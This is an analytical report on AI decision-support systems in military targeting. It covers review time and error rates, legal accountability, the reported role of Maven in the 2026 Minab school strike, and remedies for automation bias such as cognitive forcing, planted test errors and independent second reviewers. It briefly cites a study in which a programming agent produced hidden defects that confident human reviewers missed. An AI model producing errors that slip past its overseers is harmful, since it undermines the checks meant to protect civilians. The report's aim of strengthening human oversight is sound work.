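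All three trials began after most of the orientation was over. The organisers had already told the crews what the commander wanted, and the assessors judged whether plans could work, not whether they would win a fight. Newer trials may go further. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but the article gives no times or error rates. After a related trial in May 2026, Ohlund reported a significant acceleration in decisions, though the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

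### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

A force that uses software to find targets quickly can still take its time approving them. Suppose a system proposes 500 targets a day, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers approve all 450 good ones. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes when they spend ten minutes on each target, but only 20 per cent when they spend 20 seconds. They would approve 10 wrong targets a day at the slower pace and 40 at the faster one.

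| | Ten-minute review | Twenty-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets caught | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Reviewer-hours a day | 83.3 | 2.8 |
| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | 11 | 1 |

The longer review takes about 80 more staff hours a day and stops 30 more wrong strikes, or one for every 2.7 hours of work. That requires ten extra reviewers, which is a small number, especially if AI saves anywhere near as many staff as its supporters claim.

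Extra reviewers can't help with a target that is about to move, but urgent targets don't justify rushing the rest. Suppose 50 of the 500 targets are about to move, and one in ten is a mistake, as in the rest of the list. Reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of those 50 and ten minutes on each of the other 450. They miss four mistakes among the urgent targets and nine among the others, for a total of 13, compared with 40 when they rush every target. The work takes about 75 hours.

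The catch rates are assumptions, and the real ones could be less favourable. A ten-minute review won't help if the reviewer sees only the evidence that led to the software's error, or if the building's entry in the database is years old. Reviewers might also reject some good targets, which would reduce the benefit of a longer check. A force could measure both effects by planting known mistakes among its practice targets and timing the reviews.

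The number of targets matters as well as accuracy. If the system starts proposing 1,000 targets a day at the same error rate, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each one will need 167 hours to review a day's targets and will let 20 mistakes through instead of ten. Wrong strikes will probably kill more people, even though they make up the same percentage of all strikes.

### More lawful targets

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that a system that made no mistakes could still increase destruction. The law of war forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, but it doesn't require a force to attack every lawful target. Armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and attack everything the law allows.

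Decision-support systems can remove part of that practical limit. At the rates in Shereshevsky's illustration, people would find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system would find 18,250. Suppose each strike kills one civilian on average, and a lawyer correctly judges each death proportionate to the military advantage. Striking every target would kill 100 civilians a year at the human rate and 18,250 at the AI rate. The legal test compares expected civilian harm with military advantage for each attack separately, so all 18,250 strikes could be lawful.

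Shereshevsky calls this argument theoretical, and he also says that AI may help forces distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, which could reduce harm. The argument depends on whether a shortage of targets was limiting strikes. If a commander already has many approved targets but few bombs, adding more won't lead to many more strikes, although it may change which targets the commander chooses. A longer list can lead to many more strikes when aircraft are waiting for targets. A shortage of targets can limit strikes even in a large air campaign, as it reportedly did in Iran.

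Forces might have caused widespread destruction without AI. Allied bombers destroyed much of Hamburg and Tokyo in the Second World War without software to list individual buildings. Shereshevsky leaves open whether forces in a bitter urban war would strike fewer places without AI systems or strike as many as human capacity allowed. It would help to have records of how many lawful targets a force knew about, how many it did not strike, and why.

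He and Shany suggest tightening the rule on proportionality for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if it would cause more than a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow such harm only for high-value targets. But states would have to agree on what "high-value" means, and defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

### When waiting is worth it

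A commander deciding whether to wait has to compare how quickly the opportunity will disappear with how quickly useful information will arrive. Suppose a vehicle has an 80 per cent chance of being a missile launcher. A correct strike does one unit of good and a wrong strike does three units of harm. Striking now does an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 units of net good.

In ten minutes, a drone will be close enough to identify the vehicle with certainty. If the vehicle has a chance *d* of leaving before then, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *d*), because the commander will strike only if the vehicle is a launcher and is still there. At a 50 per cent chance of losing it, waiting is worth 0.4, compared with 0.2 for striking now. Waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the vehicle is below 75 per cent.

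The answer changes if an escaped launcher will kill people. If an escape does two units of harm, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − 3*d*), and it is better only when the chance of escape is below 25 per cent. If a missile is incoming, there may be no later chance to act. Waiting also gains the commander nothing if the drone can't improve on the current picture. CSET warns that some uncertainty, such as what the enemy will do next, never goes away, so a headquarters can also wait too long for information it will never get.

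These calculations leave out the law, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who has time to check a target again may therefore have a duty to do so, even if the odds seem good enough. This applies most clearly to fixed targets. A warehouse that planners listed weeks before a war will usually still be there ten minutes or a day later, and in that time somebody may notice that it is now a school.

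## Who is accountable for a machine-recommended decision?

Suppose nobody notices that the warehouse has become a school, and the force destroys it. When parents ask who is accountable, they may be asking about legal liability, meaning who broke the law and whether anyone will stand trial or pay compensation. They may want a senior officer to answer for what happened under his command, even if nobody committed a crime. Navies have long dismissed captains who were asleep when their ships ran aground. Or the parents may want an explanation of what the staff saw and knew, and why they approved the strike.

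Soldiers use "command responsibility" to mean an officer's duty to answer for his unit. Lawyers use it more narrowly to mean a superior's guilt when he knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In either sense, judging an officer fairly requires an explanation of how he reached his decision. A court can't decide what he should have known until it finds out what was on his screen.

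### One mistaken strike, five people

At least five people contributed to the strike on the imaginary warehouse.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer who supplied the data | The building held weapons eight years ago | Rechecked the entry or marked it as old |
| Software developer | The program trusts whatever the database contains | Added a warning for old entries |
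| Staff officer who set the limits | Old entries could go forward without a new picture | Required a recent picture of every building |
| Analyst | The label, the coordinates and a high ranking | Looked for a recent picture, if she had the time and access |
| Approving commander | A lawyer had reviewed the list of 80 targets | Asked how old the data were, or cut the list |

Any of the five people might have prevented the strike, but none of them knew that the building was a school. Four of them relied on what the first had entered in the database, so together they gave less protection against a mistake than five independent checks would have.

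The analyst was the most likely to discover the truth about this building but had the least power over how the headquarters worked. The staff officer and the commander never looked closely at the building, but their choices affected every target on the list. An inquiry that asks only who approved this target will probably concentrate on the analyst and the commander. A complete inquiry would also have to ask who decided that eight-year-old data were good enough.

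### What the law requires

The rules on attacks apply whatever software the attacker uses. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective. Both duties are customary law and apply to the war with Iran, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026).

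"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew with 40 seconds to stop a missile can check very little. Planners who listed a warehouse weeks before a war can order a new satellite picture and compare it with the old one.

AI may make this duty stricter. If software can compare old and new pictures of a thousand buildings in an afternoon, a check that was once impracticable becomes feasible, and an army that owns the software has less excuse for skipping it. Lack of time is a weak excuse if the army chose both the date of the attack and the number of targets. Its lawyers could reply that a sudden, massive first strike may destroy missiles that would otherwise kill people, and the rule does allow for military considerations. But that doesn't seem to explain why a fixed building with no urgent military value had to be in the first wave.

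Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a version of this test in its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when making reasonable use of the available information. The test protects a commander who made an honest mistake, but gives less protection to one who had the information and didn't look at it.

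It is unsettled how sceptical a reasonable commander should be of a machine's recommendation. Commanders presumably don't need to understand the mathematics, just as they don't need to know how a radar works. But they could ask how old the data are, how often the system has been wrong and whether anyone has tested it in this kind of terrain. If nobody can answer, relying on the system for a strike near civilians looks much less reasonable.

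Breaking the duty to take precautions isn't automatically a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a war crime requires an attacker to target civilians wilfully or to launch an indiscriminate attack. After a sincere mistake, the state may owe compensation even though no individual is guilty. The doctrine of command responsibility may not apply either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can count as wilfulness, which matters here because officers who rely too much on software are more likely to be careless than malicious.

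### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". It also requires rigorous testing, training and procedures for each weapon.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so its rules, including those on testing, appear to apply to a cruise missile that flies to coordinates a person approved, but not to stand-alone software that put those coordinates on the target list. The Pentagon has other guidelines on AI, but KJZZ reported that officials don't always follow them.

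Even for weapons, the directive leaves some questions of responsibility open. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, so the swarm hunts for them one by one. If the swarm then attacks something unlawfully, it's unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target is responsible.

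In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update appears to have become public by late 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. After a mistake, a commander would therefore answer mainly to superiors who may have ordered the pace that led to it.

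Congress may put the directive's phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 that covers both autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Depending on the final definitions, it could extend the standard to decision support, but a court would still have to work out what level of judgment is appropriate when a captain has 30 seconds to decide.

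### Is anybody responsible?

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). They argue that it is fair to blame people only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. The developer of a learning system can't foresee each of its outputs, and its user can't control them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, because it can't feel guilt or suffer punishment. Nobody, then, may be fully to blame for a wrongful death.

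The accountability gap should be smaller with decision support than with autonomous weapons, because a person always approves the strike. But a captain who cannot inspect the evidence and has no time to ask for it has little more control than the user of an autonomous weapon. Investigators can identify her as the person who approved the strike, but her approval does not show that she could have made a better decision.

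The usual answer is that commanders remain accountable for choosing the tool and deciding how to use it. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land, but he knows roughly how far shells scatter, so he is responsible if he fires them next to a hospital. Similarly, a commander who knows that software gets one building in 50 wrong is responsible for using it on a crowded city without further checks. The Israeli military takes a similar position on its systems in Gaza, saying that they are aids and that a commander always makes the decision.

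This reply is convincing when the commander knew the error rate and had a real choice. It is weaker when nobody had measured the error rate, or when his superiors ordered him to use the system and meet a quota. Responsibility then moves to the people who fielded the system untested or set the quota. In practice, a dozen people will often each bear a small share of the blame, and no court or promotion board is used to dealing with that.

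The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish drew on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

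The case of Nathan White's jet partly fits the idea of a crumple zone, because an Army board blamed one officer although the Army itself had trained Patriot crews to trust a system with known faults. But the officer could have aborted the interceptor, so he had some control. The idea is a warning against blaming operators too quickly, and doesn't prove that a particular operator was blameless.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in the 2000s that a weapon's interface can act as a moral buffer, distancing people from the consequences of their actions and letting them feel that the computer made the decision. Skitka's study gives this some support, since students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions.

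Moral buffering and the crumple zone could affect the same captain. She might feel before a strike that the software had largely made the decision, even though everyone else would later attribute it to her.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. The investigative outlet Drop Site News reported at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to an NPR interview in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

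American forces almost certainly fired the missiles. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had also found the United States responsible. President Trump had at first blamed Iran without giving evidence.

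The Pentagon has not published its findings, so nearly everything about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts agree that the data were outdated. The school's building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base, and Central Command officers created the coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The site had since acquired walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The school also had its own website. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

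#### Human error and AI

In March, sources told Semafor that human error had caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI or other data programs were at fault. It also reported that Claude, the language model inside Maven, does not directly create targets.

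In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. Its sources said an order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had helped staff condense hours of work on target lists into minutes. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

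Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts are compatible, because relying too heavily on software is a human error. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. None of the experiments on military personnel tested for that kind of error.

In July, however, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici adds that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and two sources said that senior commanders' decision to ignore the warnings contributed to the Minab school strike.

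It is hard to see why staff would rely on software to catch old data while their superiors were dismissing its warnings. There may have been two programs, one that showed the age of each entry and another, Maven, that staff expected to detect contradictions. Or the alerts may have been so common that people stopped reading them. Which explanation is right matters for blame, because an officer who overrides a warning is more culpable than one who never saw it.

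The public accounts don't establish whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or merely displayed an entry that people had already selected. They also don't establish who, if anyone, dismissed an alert about this site. A force without AI might also have struck the school, because the wrong classification was years old and people using the same database could have made the same mistake, though a slower campaign would have given them more time to find the error.

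Zee News reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, denied being responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. After the strike, it reportedly added tools that re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that an automated check was technically possible, which bears on what precautions were feasible. It doesn't make the company liable, since its customer may never have asked for such tools before.

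#### Was it a crime?

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in its strikes on Minab and Lamerd. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court requires to convict. A White House spokeswoman rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

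The evidence about warnings could determine whether individuals are held accountable. If a senior officer knew that the data were years old and approved the target to save time, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless. If he saw only a current-looking entry on a long list, his mistake may have been reasonable, and the people who designed the process and cut the staff would be open to stronger criticism.

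### What a log can prove

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. If Central Command kept good records, someone there could look up the answer.

The Pentagon may not always have such records. Strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 were reportedly AI-enabled, but the Department of War said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, gives the department's answer in one sentence. It could mean that the department kept no records or that it couldn't match them to particular strikes. Either would be awkward, because an official had spoken publicly about Maven's role in the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria.

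A useful log would save the database entry as it stood that day, with its date and source. It would also record the software version, the settings, every warning on the screen, how long each person had the file open, and who approved or rejected the target. Software can easily record most of this. Without such a log, investigators would have to depend on memory, which is unreliable, since pilots in a simulator have remembered warning signs that never appeared.

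The USS Vincennes's own data showed that Flight 655 was climbing. Without that data, investigators might have believed the crew's reports that the aircraft was descending.

Logs could also reveal problems before a disaster. Suppose 20 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong. An auditor who thoroughly checks 50 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and checking 150 raises the chance to about 96 per cent. A force could run this audit while still planning the campaign. But the auditor would need fresh evidence, because a log of the old database would only repeat the original mistake.

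A log is much worse at showing what people thought. It might record that an analyst had a file open for ten minutes, even if she spent nine of them on the telephone. If officers know that inspectors check the timing, some will leave files open to look careful. A log also can't fully explain why a learning system gave a target a high score. Engineers who have saved the exact program and data can rerun it and see which changes alter the score, but they may still not find a reason that a commander could have assessed.

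Where a decision log begins affects who gets the blame. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A log that starts when a target reaches an analyst will record her name, the time and her click. It will leave out an earlier order to hit 1,000 targets in a day, staff cuts and a colleague's note in another system, so she could be blamed for failures she had little control over. To judge her fairly, investigators would need equally detailed records of the people who set the limits and the schedule.

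With those records, AI-assisted decisions could be easier to audit than older ones, which often left little more than a signature and some recollections, but only if the force keeps the logs and lets someone independent read them. In October 2026, Pentagon officials told colleagues they intended to hold back the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other officials said the report had been almost complete for months. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completing it. But a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

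## How can human review stay effective at speed?

A log can expose a bad review only after the strike. Preventing the mistake requires changing the review itself. Researchers have tested several ways to do so, but nearly always on civilians, which limits how well the results apply to military reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak signs of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Five of the nine studies that did find it used online workers with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. A remedy that helps those workers may do less for a trained analyst, though an analyst ten hours into a shift may resemble them more closely.

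### Training on known errors

Patriot crews didn't know that tests had shown their software misclassifying aircraft. Units could address this by collecting a system's recorded mistakes and having operators practise catching them. CSET also recommends that units recertify regularly and appoint an officer to document errors, much as the services already report accidents. Training has to keep up with software changes, which can be frequent. Developers revised Maven every 90 days during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla changed its Autosteer software in 2023 without training drivers, who got only a written summary they could ignore.

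The evidence for training is modest. Explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced one kind of error but not the other, and Kahn and colleagues couldn't show that training explained the West Point cadets' better results. Training takes days before a deployment but doesn't slow decisions, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's

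An analyst who sees the label "armoured vehicle" first may look only for signs that it is right. Software can instead show her the image and the location but hide the label until she has recorded her own answer. She still saves the time it would have taken to find the vehicle.

Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in earlier experiments on single decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective measures frustrating. A bored analyst could type anything to make the label appear. The West Point cadets also answered before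 they saw advice, but no group saw the advice first, so their results can't show whether the order helped.

The analyst should also be able to answer "not enough evidence", which a screen with only approve and reject buttons doesn't allow. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice cut the share of such answers by about 16 percentage points. Higher stakes made no measurable difference.

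The method adds perhaps a minute or two to the review of a drone image. It fails for a score based on thousands of phone records, because the analyst can't form her own judgement from the records in any reasonable time.

### Explanations, sources and doubt

Software that explains its recommendations may not help people catch more mistakes, though many designers hope it will. A program can explain a wrong label as fluently as a right one, using the same faulty data that produced the error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but the experiment gave no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

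Reviewers can score higher without judging any better. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 recommendations are right, and explanations lead reviewers to accept five more of the 100, regardless of whether they are right. On average, reviewers then accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, so they make three more correct decisions overall. If only half the recommendations were right, their average score wouldn't change.

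Explanations can also draw attention away from what needs checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes and found that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. Users liked the explanations, but they accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions.

Sources seem more useful. In two online experiments reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and wrong claims seem less accurate. This could help reviewers tell them apart, though the experiments measured perceived accuracy, not decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations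 reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence.

Sources help only if people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A recent, dated photograph beside the label might therefore help reviewers more than a paragraph of reasons, although *Black Box Warfare* apparently didn't test whether such detail makes approvals more accurate.

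Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people a programming agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. For someone reviewing a military target, "Does a picture from this month show a playground?" is a much better check than the generic "Is this target valid?"

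Software can also flag uncertain answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that found people rely less on wrong answers that begin with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

### A second reviewer who can't see the verdict

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that a tired or careless analyst missed. If each misses 20 per cent of mistakes and they work independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. If the second reviewer accepts the analyst's approval without checking half the time, the pair will miss 12 per cent, and half the benefit of the second review is lost. If both rely on the same eight-year-old photograph, they may both miss a school that has opened since it was taken, however many times they check.

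The best evidence on hiding one reviewer's verdict from another comes from breast screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 1.1 million women in England. Two specialists had read each woman's scans. When one specialist wanted to recall a woman for tests, the other disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if the verdict was hidden and 33.0 per cent if it was visible. Of the women recalled, 22.1 per cent had cancer when the verdict was hidden and 20.6 per cent when it was visible. The study found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected.

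The comparison was not randomised, and specialists at centres that hid verdicts recalled fewer women even when reading first. The influence was also fairly small, since specialists who could see a colleague's recall decisions still rejected a third of them. An army captain may find it harder to reject a colonel's decision.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes an automated second check, in which a live AI "red team" generates legal, ethical and strategic objections to each strike, but it reports no trial. Such a program would presumably need its own data to avoid repeating the original error. A human second check roughly doubles the staff time but adds little delay if both people work at once.

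### Planting false recommendations

As a system improves, its mistakes become rare and reviewers stop finding them. Airport screeners have the same problem because bombs are rare in luggage. Many countries require airports to project stored images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener that the weapon was a test. The method also identifies screeners who miss too many of these images, although Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that unrealistic images could make it less effective.

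Planted tests may improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. Adding 50 test displays, with the answer revealed afterwards, helped students find more of the real Ts without more false alarms. The tests helped whether they came in a block or were scattered through the task. Students took slightly longer to decide there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

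In later experiments, planting targets mostly helped people find other targets that resembled the planted ones. An army worried that old databases still list schools as military sites should therefore plant outdated entries for its reviewers to catch. Planting tractors mislabelled as tanks would mainly train them to spot mislabelled tractors.

A test of this kind can reveal alarming drops in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites Dratsch's study, in which radiologists received ten correct suggestions, then wrong ones on 12 of 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

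A targeting cell would need many planted errors to measure a catch rate reliably. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. If a whole team catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests also recording how long people spend verifying. The force should count the good targets that reviewers reject too, since a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

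Planting five fake cases among 100 real ones would add about 5 per cent to the reviewers' work. On a live system, the software must withdraw every fake case before an approval of it can reach a crew. Until engineers can guarantee that, the force should plant fake cases only in exercises.

### Minimum review times

A minimum review time would stop commanders from cutting a ten-minute review to 20 seconds. The minimum could rise with the expected harm to civilians. For 100 planned targets, reviewers might spend at least five minutes on each of the 60 with no civilians nearby, 15 minutes on each of the 30 with a few, and an hour on each of the ten that pose the greatest danger to civilians. These reviews would take at least 22.5 hours in total, or a shift each for three people.

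No published experiment appears to have tested such a scale with military reviewers, and related research is discouraging. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not stop people from missing rare targets. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice to pathologists, notes that earlier studies disagree about how time pressure affects automation bias. A reviewer can let a compulsory ten minutes pass without reviewing anything, so the rule should require a task that takes time, such as obtaining a new picture.

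A worse problem is that the estimate of expected harm relies on the same data that may be wrong. If a database lists a school as a military building, the estimate of civilian deaths will be low, and the school would get the five-minute review. Basing the minimum review time on the age of the data and the distance to the nearest homes would partly avoid this problem.

### Limits set in advance

A commander can also decide beforehand where a system may operate. CSET recommends setting the time, place and context for its use, and preparing units to change the software's settings as conditions change. These measures address the risk that software will fail in conditions it wasn't trained for. For example, a commander could keep a program trained on desert pictures switched off over farmland until someone has tested it there.

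Designers can build a similar limit into software by having it give no answer when its confidence is low, which is called selective prediction. In a study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more cases (false negatives). Perhaps some of them took the lack of an answer to mean that nothing was wrong. A targeting screen should therefore display "not assessed" instead of leaving the area blank.

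Limits take no time during an attack, but they can mean missed opportunities, such as a real launcher that the software might have found in the forbidden area.

### Keeping generals out of the captain's decision

Even with these measures, a general could still interrupt the captain who carries them out. An army could restrict live video to the commander running the operation and the level immediately above. Or it could let everyone watch but require senior officers to speak through the chain of command. The second rule seems better, because some headquarters in Iraq saw enemy positions that the unit on the ground could not see. A general could still pass on a warning under this rule, but could not speak directly to a squad.

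A reasonable rule would let a general interrupt a captain only to stop an apparently unlawful attack, prevent friendly fire or pass on urgent information the captain lacks, and would require the general to record his reason. The rule would delay some useful advice, and a determined general could call almost anything urgent. But the records would at least let the army count interruptions, and no such count exists for Iraq.

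Exercises with the network cut address a different weakness. Captains who can always ask headquarters may stop deciding for themselves. Instructors could disconnect a company for six hours, change the situation so that its orders no longer fit, and see whether it still achieves the commander's aim. They should also watch the headquarters when the network returns, since a general who demands all the missing reports has learned little from the exercise. The case for both measures rests on officers' experience and common sense, and no published trial seems to show that either reduces micromanagement.

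### What states have agreed

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) by October 2024. It says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers officers who approve software's recommendations as well as those who launch autonomous weapons. Each state decides how long the training lasts, what counts as passing and whether to measure the results.

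A UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 text, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The December version, *Rolling text* (2025), changed this to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible". Dropping "detect" is unfortunate, because a state can claim to prevent a bias that it never measures. The December text also calls for understandable interfaces, realistic testing, and limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It does not cover software that only advises a person.

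The July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, provisions that the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called essential. The group dropped those terms from the final report it adopted in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which doesn't list automation bias among the deletions. The final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control.

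The report isn't legally binding. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots wanted the group's safeguards to become legal duties, while Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms of control, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows. In November, states will consider whether to endorse the report and what to do next. Even a binding version would let an army choose whether to test its reviewers seriously or just give them an hour-long slide presentation.

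### A building and a missile

Adding checks may slow an army enough that it loses to a faster enemy. War on the Rocks accepts this risk but argues that redesigned oversight can be both fast and good. A simpler solution is to reserve most of the added review time for high-stakes decisions that can wait. For example, an army with 1,000 buildings on its target list can strike the 200 it has reviewed while it works on the rest. This fails if success depends on hitting all 1,000 at once, although an army that chooses when to attack can start reviewing earlier.

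Suppose a headquarters is planning a strike on a building for next week while also defending a town against missiles, with 40 seconds to decide on each missile.

| | Planned strike on a building | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Reviewers practise on outdated entries | Commander limits the area, hours and types of target; crews practise with false tracks |
| Own judgement | Analyst describes the building before seeing the label | Crew looks for a contradiction, such as a friendly flight route |
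| Second check | Another reviewer uses a new picture and can't see the verdict | Screen shows data from a separate radar |
| If doubt remains | Hold the strike and investigate | Follow a default set for that area |
| Afterwards | Auditors check a sample | Crew and engineers replay every engagement |

For the building, the analyst might take five minutes to form a judgement and three to compare it with the software's. The second reviewer might take ten. Under British doctrine, a lawyer considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. If they take 15 minutes together and the commander takes five, the total is 38 minutes. A thousand buildings would take about 633 hours, or two days' work for 40 people, and the commander would have to delegate all but the most dangerous approvals.

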